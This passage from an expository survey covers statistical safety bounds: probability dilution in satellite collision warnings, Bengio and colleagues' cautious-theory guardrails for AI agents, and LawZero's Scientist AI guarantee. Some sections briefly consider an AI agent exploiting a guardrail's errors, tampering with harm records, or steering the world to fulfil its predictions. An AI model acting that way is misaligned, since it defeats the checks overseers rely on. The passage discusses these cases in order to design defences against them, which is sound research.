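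The Bayesian can also object that the theorem relies on propositions designed to cause trouble. The proof uses a tiny region around the true value, which nobody could choose without already knowing that value. Suppose the drone's true crash rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean flights, developers with a uniform prior are more than 99.99% sure that the rate does not lie between 0.9999 and 1.0001 in 10,000. They are wrong, but no decision depends on whether the rate falls within such a narrow range.

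Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would seek out such a proposition, but they answer that practical problems determine which propositions must be assessed. A satellite operator, for example, has to ask whether two satellites will collide. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, adds an example in which the false proposition covers a large range. He simulated 1,000 datasets of 25 points scattered around a nearly flat line that crosses zero at −3. A Bayesian analysis with a standard default prior tended to assign a high probability to the false claim that the line crosses zero above −1. Martin currently conjectures that false confidence tends to arise when a question concerns a non-linear function of the parameters, such as the ratio that gives this crossing point.

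Finally, the Bayesian replies that the remedy for poor data is to count the value of further measurement. Compare two passes, each with a collision probability of 1 in 2 million. In the first, the analysts predict a direct hit, with an uncertainty of 10 kilometres. In the second, they predict a miss of about 430 metres, with an uncertainty of 100 metres. More tracking would probably just confirm the second prediction. In the first case, tracking that reduced the uncertainty to 100 metres would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of raising the alarm, and would catch 98% of direct hits. A Bayesian who counts this value may order more tracking in the first case but not in the second. Balch and colleagues also recommend gathering more data before moving a satellite, so the two sides agree on what to do while there is still time.

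The Bayesian interprets the number better. If the prior matches how often collisions really happen, one in a million is the right forecast for a poorly tracked pass. But Balch and colleagues are right that limiting this number does not control how many collisions the alarm misses. Among 100 million poorly tracked passes, about 100 would end in a collision, and the alarm would miss them all. Both claims can be true because the forecast is the probability of a collision given the data, while the miss rate is the probability of no alarm given that the objects are on a collision course.

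The theorem adds little to this, because it shows that troublesome propositions exist, not that any particular question is one of them. The satellite calculation does not depend on it. The Bayesian reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that somebody chose the prior and will act on the value of more data. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the standard calculation implicitly uses a prior under which every position in infinite space is equally likely. They found that limiting this prior to the volume analysts search usually has very little effect on the result. But a rule that only compares the probability with a limit treats the two passes above as identical.

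### How NASA's analysts treat a diluted probability

Hejduk and colleagues, who worked on NASA's collision-warning programme, acknowledge that a diluted probability is no evidence of safety. They divide the possible results as follows:

| | Probability above the limit | Probability below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Precise data | Risky | Safe |
| Data so poor that the probability is diluted | Risky | No conclusion |

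Hejduk and colleagues nevertheless recommend not moving the satellite when the analysis is inconclusive, because moving it interrupts its work and has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They also note that about 500,000 pieces of debris are large enough to destroy a typical spacecraft, while the catalogue of tracked objects had only about 22,000 entries. They would therefore treat an inconclusive pass as a small addition to the risk operators already accept from untracked debris.

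They tested two more cautious rules on about 11,000 past events involving 12 NASA spacecraft. The peak rule keeps the predicted miss distance m fixed and reduces σ until the probability reaches its maximum, about 0.37 × (R/m)². In one archived case, this raised the probability from 7 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10,000. The overlap rule, which is similar to the one Balch and colleagues propose, calls for action if a 95% confidence region touches the target. Two days before the pass, when operators usually have to decide, the ordinary limit called for action in 48 events with diluted probabilities, the peak rule in 95 and the overlap rule in 364.

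Balch and colleagues call NASA's position "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", but concede that present tracking may not allow both few collisions and few manoeuvres. The comparison with untracked debris is a good argument against moving a satellite to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, but a poor one against tracking the object better, which can reduce this risk even though it can't reduce the risk from debris that nobody can see. NASA's approach does not seem to have changed much recently, since its August revision made only minor updates to the main volume of its collision-avoidance handbook (NASA, 2026).

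### Confidence distributions and tests of the miss distance

*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) keeps additive beliefs but changes how analysts calculate them. For each possible true distance, it calculates the chance that the measured distance would be at least as large as the one observed. Treating these chances as cumulative probabilities gives a "confidence distribution" for the true distance. This distribution can assign positive confidence to a distance of exactly zero, and that confidence does not vanish as σ grows. For a measured distance of 1, a combined radius of 2 and a σ of 100, the confidence in a collision is almost 1, whereas a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives practically zero.

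The paper shows that this method meets the validity criterion for "no collision", and argues that analysts need no protection for propositions they don't care about. It also objects to the non-additive beliefs that Balch and colleagues prefer. If the true distance equals the combined radius, the belief in a collision is zero half the time, so an operator who acts only on a positive belief will miss half of these collisions. The overlap rule avoids this problem because it calls for action whenever the data don't rule out a collision.

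The confidence in a collision equals a p-value, the probability of measuring a distance at least as large as the observed one if the true distance equaled the combined radius. A small p-value is evidence that the objects will miss. A p-value of 10–50%, which is common several days before a pass, means only that the data can't yet rule out a collision. Carpenter and colleagues warn against reading it as a 10–50% probability of collision.

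One study compared an approximate p-value with the usual probability of collision on 19,317 real encounters, each altered to create one hit and one near miss. The p-value separated hits from misses better when the two were hard to tell apart. But half of these cases were hits, whereas real collisions are extremely rare. Carpenter and colleagues count only one missed detection in low Earth orbit, the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

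The main drawback is therefore false alarms. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, proved in 2025 that the usual probability never exceeds this p-value. They also applied both to a NASA dataset of about 76,000 encounters. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each, the usual probability flagged 315 encounters and the p-value flagged 11,576. Raising the p-value's limit to 1 in 10 reduced its total to 5,246, but it no longer flagged 79 of the 315 that the usual probability had flagged. The records include no actual collisions, so they can't show which method was right about those 79.

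### Approving a learned system on a low averaged risk

The same problem can affect a learned system if it fails only in a narrow range of parameter values. Suppose the drone's controller always loses control when the frame's natural vibration frequency is between 79.9 and 80.1 hertz, and never otherwise. The developers measure a frequency of 80 hertz. If the measurement uncertainty is 0.1 hertz, the averaged probability of failure is 68%. If the uncertainty is 10 hertz, the probability is only 0.8%, and the design passes a 1% limit. As with Fleet B's fault, every drone shares the same frame, so the whole fleet will crash if the measurement is right.

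A simple calculation shows how much protection a limit gives. Suppose a regulator approves designs whose posterior probability of a dangerous fault is at most α. If the prior is right, at most a share α of the approved designs have the fault. The share of faulty designs that pass is therefore at most

α / (prior probability of a fault).

If 1% of designs have the fault and α is 1 in 10,000, at most 1% of faulty designs pass. If only one design in a million has it, as with collisions among satellite passes, the formula gives 100, which sets no limit because a proportion can't exceed 1. Every design then has a fault probability below α before anyone tests it. A developer who wants approval gains nothing from testing, because a test can only leave the design approved or lead to its rejection.

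Poorer data can make a system look safer only if the system could pass with no data at all. Under the uniform prior, the drone's averaged crash probability starts at one half, and the developers can lower it only by accumulating clean flights. But if they begin 99.999% sure that the controller is faultless, and spread the rest of their belief uniformly, the averaged probability is 1 in 200,000 before the first flight.

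A regulator can detect this by asking what the averaged risk would have been with no test data. If that figure is already below the limit, the regulator should also ask what share of dangerous systems the tests would have caught. If that share is small, the right verdict is "no conclusion", as in NASA's table, even if the averaged risk is very low.

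## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

An averaged risk can be low simply because the data are too poor to identify the dangerous possibility. Developers can avoid this problem by instead using the highest chance of harm from the proposed action under any theory that is still plausible given the data. Poor data then leave more theories plausible, which can raise the figure but can't lower it.

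In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove guarantees for this approach. They intend them for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. Nobody can test a system in every possible situation beforehand, so the guardrail would calculate the risk of each action when it is proposed. The guardrail could serve as the verifier in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework.

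### Three theories about a flight in the rain

A theory, τ (tau), gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The true theory, τ*, generates the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the developers have a list of theories, possibly infinite, that includes τ*. Each theory has a prior weight P(τ), which Bayes' theorem updates on the observed data D to give a posterior P(τ | D). The probability that action x causes harm under theory τ is h(τ, x). The guardrail needs an upper bound on h(τ*, x), although nobody knows which theory is τ*.

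Suppose someone proposes a drone flight in heavy rain, and the developers have three theories about how rain affects the sensors.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: rain hardly affects the sensors | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Moderate: rain weakens the sensors | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Severe: rain often blinds the sensors | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The products add up to an average crash probability of 0.0068, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the flight. If the severe theory is true, the real risk is more than 70 times the average.

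Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging is like taking a vote, which gives the wrong answer if the member who is right is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but then a single member with an absurd theory could block everything. The rule therefore has to depend on how plausible each theory is.

Their simplest rule, from Proposition 3.3, picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. Here it picks the severe theory, and the bound is 0.5. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The true theory then eventually has the highest posterior. Once it does, the theory that the rule picks, τ̃, satisfies

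P(τ* | D) h(τ̃, x) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃, x) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*, x).

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) shows that the bound is at least the true harm probability. But the developers can't tell when they have enough data for the bound to hold. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for a system whose actions affect what it observes next.

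A second rule avoids both problems. The developers rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a cut-off α (alpha) between 0 and 1. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest harm probability among the theories they keep. In the example, the moderate theory's posterior is about 0.091 times the combined posterior (0.09/0.99), and the severe theory's is 0.01 times the combined posterior (0.01/1).

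| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | Mild, moderate, severe | 0.5 |
| Above 0.01, up to about 0.091 | Mild, moderate | 0.01 |
| Above about 0.091 | Mild | 0.001 |

Conservative Bayesian inference searches for the worst prior that fits an assessor's beliefs, whereas this rule uses a single prior and searches for the worst theory. The rule's bound on harm depends heavily on α.

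### Why the true theory usually stays in the set

The bound can fail if misleading data push the true theory out of the set. Proposition 4.2 limits this risk. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The proof follows the quantity W = 1/P(τ* | D), which rises whenever the true theory loses posterior probability. Let P(z | τ*) be the probability of the next observation, z, under the true theory, and let M(z) be its probability averaged over the posterior. By Bayes' theorem,

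new W = W × M(z) / P(z | τ*).

The true theory generates z, so the expected value of the new W is

Σ P(z | τ*) × W × M(z) / P(z | τ*) = W × Σ M(z) ≤ W,

where the sums run over every z that can occur under τ*. The true probabilities cancel, and the values of M(z) add up to at most one. W therefore never rises on average, whatever rival theories are on the list. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, or a martingale if its average stays exactly level.

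For example, suppose the drone really crashes on 10% of flights, and the only rival theory puts the rate at 50%. If the two theories start with equal weight, W is 2. After a safe flight, W falls to 1.56, and after a crash, it rises to 6. The average of W after one flight is 0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 6, which is 2 again.

If a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price. Setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2.

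The other two propositions follow quickly. Suppose α is below δP(τ*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory then never falls below α. The combined posterior in the test for keeping a theory can't exceed one, so the true theory always passes. This is Proposition 4.4. If the set contains the true theory, the highest harm probability in the set can't be lower than the true one. That gives Proposition 4.5:

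P(h(τ*, x) ≤ cautious bound, at every time and for every action x | τ*) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the three rain theories started with equal prior weights, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The developers can choose 0.016, which excludes the severe theory and gives a bound of 0.01. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps the severe theory and raises the bound fiftyfold, to 0.5.

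### What the 95% covers

Proposition 4.5 gives a frequentist guarantee, like a confidence bound, even though the procedure uses a prior and a posterior. In at least 95% of the histories that the true theory could produce, the cautious bound is never too low.

The guarantee also holds at all times simultaneously, so developers can check the bound after each flight and stop whenever they like. Doing this with an ordinary confidence bound would raise its error rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use the same martingale to construct sets of parameter values that remain valid under such repeated checking. They stress that the resulting statements are frequentist, although the calculation is Bayesian.

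The bound for the rainy flight is 0.01 at 95% confidence. Separately, given this particular dataset, the posterior assigns a 1% probability to the severe theory, under which the bound is fifty times too low. That 1% is only as reliable as the prior, whereas the 95% confidence level would hold even for a prior that matched nobody's beliefs, provided that it gave the true theory enough weight for the chosen α.

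### The price of an unknown prior weight

Developers can't check that condition directly, because they don't know which theory is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced this way of selecting theories in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for a system that imitates a person. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true theory, and acknowledge that programmers will have to estimate that weight. A bad estimate can remove the guarantee. With an α of one in 100 million, the chance of ever losing the true theory is at most about 1% if its prior weight is one in a million. If its prior weight is one in a billion, the formula's limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

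The weight can be extremely small. Cohen and colleagues suggest a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence of text, would have a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. A realistic model of the world would need a far longer program.

For some theories, a tiny α only means that the developers must collect more data before dropping them. Suppose a theory on which the drone crashes once in 1,000 flights starts with the same weight as one on which it practically never crashes. Each crash-free flight reduces the relative weight of the first theory by about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the developers can drop the first theory after about 4,100 crash-free flights if the true theory has a prior weight of one third, 16,800 if that weight is one in a million, and 696,000 if it is 10⁻³⁰¹. The number of flights needed grows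 only with the logarithm of one over the prior weight.

Safe flights can't rule out every theory that predicts a crash. One such theory matches the leading theory except that it predicts a crash on flight 10,001. If that exception takes 30 extra bits to describe, the theory has about a billionth of the leading theory's weight, and 10,000 safe flights don't change that ratio. An α small enough to keep a true theory of 1,000 bits is far below one in a billion, so the developers must keep the crash theory too. The cautious bound for the next flight is therefore 1. If that flight ends safely, a theory that predicts a crash on flight 10,002 has the same effect.

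The method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas removes the need to guess the true theory's weight. It keeps each theory as long as its posterior is above δ times its own prior. A bad prior makes the set of kept theories larger but doesn't invalidate it. With theories about harm, however, the method still keeps the crash theory, because the clean flights are not evidence against it. It would also keep theories of any length that fit equally well, whereas the rule with α always keeps a finite number. The method makes the guarantee easier to obtain, but the guardrail may block even more.

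### Ten slot machines that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, called the arms of a "bandit". Each of ten features is either present or absent in each arm, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward also includes random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all start with equal weight.

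If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends; otherwise, the episode ends after 25 steps. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so seeking high rewards leads the agent towards explosions. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with four kinds of guardrail, each of which blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a set limit.

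| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths with strict limits, many with a limit of 10% |
| Averaging | Posterior predictive probability | No deaths with strict limits, frequent deaths with loose ones |
| Largest product (Proposition 3.3) | Harm probability of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, much like a low α |
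| Cautious set (Proposition 4.5) | Highest harm probability in the set | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0, frequent deaths with α near 1 |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at a limit of 10% because the risk accumulates from step to step. If every step had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of full-length episodes would end in one.

For intermediate values of α, the cautious set performed much like averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. But those values provide no useful guarantee. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. At the low end of the range, the guardrail blocked almost every action.

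In tests where the agent picked arms at random, larger values of α kept the cautious estimate at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, so it overstates how well the guardrail performs on dangerous ones, where it matters most.

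### Overcaution and other open problems

A guardrail that blocks every action prevents harm, but nobody would use it. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Their guarantee doesn't limit this error, because it only keeps the bound from being too low.

Practical guardrails also involve this trade-off. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use predictions about the consequences of an AI agent's actions. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Protection varied between models and environments, and the guardrails used substantially more computing and could reduce the number of tasks completed. They don't use the cautious bound, so the results aren't a direct test of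 it.

Asking a person for help is a possible remedy. In the system of Cohen and colleagues, an imitator keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose one model predicts left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. As the models come to agree, it asks less often.

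Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. With about half a million possible models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs. Clients ask for a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator needed help with roughly 4% of requests. A tiny α was therefore practical. But the method relies on a competent demonstrator always being available, and the models in this example couldn't include anything like a crash on flight 10,001.

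A guardrail that learns about harm from records also has to handle tampering with those records. Suppose one theory predicts when the drone causes damage, and another predicts when its log records damage. The two fit the data equally well as long as the log is accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that the set will very probably contain both theories if α is low enough. If the theory about real damage also counts interference with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere.

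Nobody can compute an exact posterior over rich theories of the world, and finding the most cautious theory requires a further search for every action. The researchers suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps, but the networks will make errors, and an AI agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. The researchers would also like bounds that need only partial theories, and a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a variable with probabilities.

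In a forum post about *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, a co-author agrees that obtaining the posterior is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

### A guarantee about training runs

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the problem of the approximating network in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of them work at or with LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, combines the Predictor, a network that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own, with a guardrail that uses those estimates.

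The design has three stages. Software first rewrites the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The developers then train the Predictor to match the Bayesian posterior given this fixed dataset. Training may reward a close match but must never reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers. Finally, the guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of giving no answer.

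A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no hidden aims, but training produces imperfect Predictors. By chance, it might produce one whose errors all help the same harmful plan get past the guardrail. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with always withholding answers. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the log-odds by 0.7 roughly doubles a small probability.

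The main theorem groups Predictors by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, among the random networks from which training starts.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share at any level of loss.

The result is

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell,

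at any step of training. The proof takes one line. At each level of loss, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all levels can't be higher. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous at any level, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then at most one training run in a million gives a dangerous Predictor.

This probability ranges over training runs, like the earlier guarantees about random seeds, so it isn't the chance that a single answer causes harm.

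The theorem also defines harm using the posterior rather than the true world. If the data contain so little about ice that the posterior assigns icy flights a low probability of harm, a Predictor that matches the posterior and approves those flights doesn't count as dangerous, even if the drones crash. The 2024 result, by contrast, bounds the probability of harm under the true theory. The newer guardrail also uses an averaged probability, which would be 0.0068 for the rainy flight, so it lacks the cautious set's protection against dilution.

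### How small the two quantities are

The theorem gives a useful number only if someone can show that C_bad × R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If a Predictor has a 1% chance of making each error, and the errors are independent, the probability of making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

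But that number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If one misunderstanding about vulnerable users would cause all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors have it, the probability is 1%. Shared causes of this kind made separately written programs fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, dangerous Predictors could similarly be much more common if the relevant errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that require many unrelated mistakes.

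The case for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. The share of dangerous Predictors could increase only through an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to, such as accuracy. This is a good reason not to expect training to select for harm itself, but it doesn't quantify the accidental links.

The paper proposes an experiment that could show the estimates are too low, which is to train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the search could not confirm the claim. Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely instead on the paper's simpler result that, with enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior and its safety approaches that of a guardrail using the exact posterior. That result gives no protection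 if training stops early.

### Assumptions and exclusions

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The wider argument for Scientist AI relies on these:

- The list of possible causal models includes a correct one, and the causes at work in the past will also operate in the future.
- The data are informative, and nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the system towards harm.
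- Software can reliably separate claims from facts. The paper states requirements for this software but doesn't supply an algorithm.
- The training loss is lowest only when the Predictor matches the posterior, and training never selects Predictors for the effects of their answers.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training doesn't make them much more common.
- A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

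Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish the last assumption. If each of 10,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check this assumption for each use, and suggest a risk budget spread over all the answers.

The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the system, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. The paper treats as a separate question whether the posterior accounts for the important dangers at all.

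### Objections to Scientist AI

A capable Predictor might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in training rewards it for doing so. The results of its answers can enter only a later training run's dataset, and developers must use the fixed data to choose between versions of the Predictor. The reply is persuasive for deliberate selection within a single run, but it depends on developers choosing this way even when another version performs better in use.

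Another objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. The design includes an Explainer that proposes statements in ordinary language that could account for an answer. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them in its calculation, so people can inspect part of the reasoning. The paper concedes that this doesn't reveal knowledge the network can't put into words. It argues that a hidden aim would still have to produce coordinated errors, so the answer to the objection again depends on how large R_shell and C_bad are.

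Critics may also doubt that a system without goals could compete with AI agents that run experiments and use tools. The proposed answer is to put those activities in separate code that people can audit, with the Predictor checking the actions. LawZero expects such a system to be useful as a guardrail for other companies' models, but the theorem does not cover the safety of the combined system.

Finally, exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale. The researchers respond that approximation errors don't give the Predictor a motive to cause harm, and that the guardrail can use wider safety margins or withhold more answers when the errors may be large. These measures bring back overcaution and work only where withholding an answer is safe. The researchers assume this and say that other cases need separate analysis. A drone on the ground can wait for a better estimate, but one flying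 through heavy rain needs a safe fallback, such as a tested landing procedure.

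## When the model behind the guarantee is wrong

The cautious bound holds only if the true theory is on the developers' list. A confidence bound holds only if the test flights resemble real ones, and a verifier's proof applies only to its world model. If one of these assumptions is false, the calculated risk can be far too low, and the error won't be visible in the calculation.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

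Suppose engineers prove that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the real risk may be much higher. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the engineers' argument is sound. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The proof gives P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself flawed.
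2. By the laws of probability, the whole risk is P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).
3. Careful experts make mistakes, so P(not A) is rarely tiny.
4. If the argument is flawed, the reason for thinking a catastrophe almost impossible is gone, so P(X | not A) is probably far above one in a billion.
5. When P(X | A) is extremely small, the second term can therefore be much larger than the first.

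Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model behind the proof is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the proved figure. Proving a risk of one in a trillion instead would leave the answer at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers had proved only 1 in 1,000, the correction would have raised the risk by about 1%, so it matters mainly for claims of extreme safety.

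Ord and colleagues support the third premise with an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units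 where another expected metric ones.

### Two colliders and their safety reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the analysis is 0.3%.

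The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because people can only observe a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the third premise, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

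Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no justification for assuming this without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper limit on the total risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed.

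Mangano's analysis reduces that chance because it combines three arguments. Mangano argues that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail in only one case in a million. As with separately written programs, a shared mistake would make that figure too low.

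The argument gives good reason to distrust a tiny probability but can't supply a reliable replacement, because nobody knows the values of the added terms. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of P(X | not A). If both terms in the worked example could be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. But someone who acts on the original figure of one in a billion is guessing too. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that figure is roughly right only if the risk given a flaw is no more than about one in a million, which is a much bolder guess than 1%.

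Ord and colleagues answer the objection that allowing for a wrong model would forbid every action, since physics could be wrong and dropping a pencil could end the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't help a drone's developers, because there are many known ways for a drone to crash.

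### Where the posterior goes when every theory is false

Bayesian updating does not necessarily expose a wrong model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified if no value of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. Even if every theory on the developers' list is false, the theories' posterior probabilities still add up to one, so the developers must give some probability to at least one of them.

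As data accumulate, that belief moves to the theory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If g is the true process and p(y | θ) is the probability of an observation y under theory θ, this divergence is

KL = the average of ln(g(y) / p(y | θ)), over observations y from g.

If no theory in the model is true, the posterior still concentrates on the one nearest the truth. A theory's distance from the truth is how much worse it predicts each observation, on average, than the truth would. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this result for a wide class of models. For a finite list of theories, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that the posterior probability of the nearest one tends to one. A small advantage is enough, because each observation multiplies the odds between two theories. An average advantage of 0.001 in log-likelihood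 per observation adds up to 10 after 10,000 observations, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

The nearest theory is the one that best fits the data as a whole, but it can be badly wrong about rare dangers. Suppose the drone crashes if a gust exceeds 22 metres per second. The developers collect weather-station records of the strongest gust in each flight-length period and assume that these speeds follow a bell curve. The speeds have a true average of 10 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, but their distribution has a heavier tail than a bell curve. Above the average, each extra metre per second roughly halves the chance of a gust that strong.

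The nearest bell curve has the same average and standard deviation as the true distribution, but it gives a gust above 22 a probability of 1 in a billion, while the true probability is 1 in 10,000. If the records show the true average and standard deviation, the developers' 95% credible bounds are as follows.

| Gust records | 95% credible bound | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 in a billion | 100,000 in a billion |
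| 10,000 | 1.5 in a billion | 100,000 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 in a billion | 100,000 in a billion |

More data makes the developers more confident in an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100,000. Using the most cautious plausible theory wouldn't help, because every bell curve that fits the records gives a probability near one in a billion.

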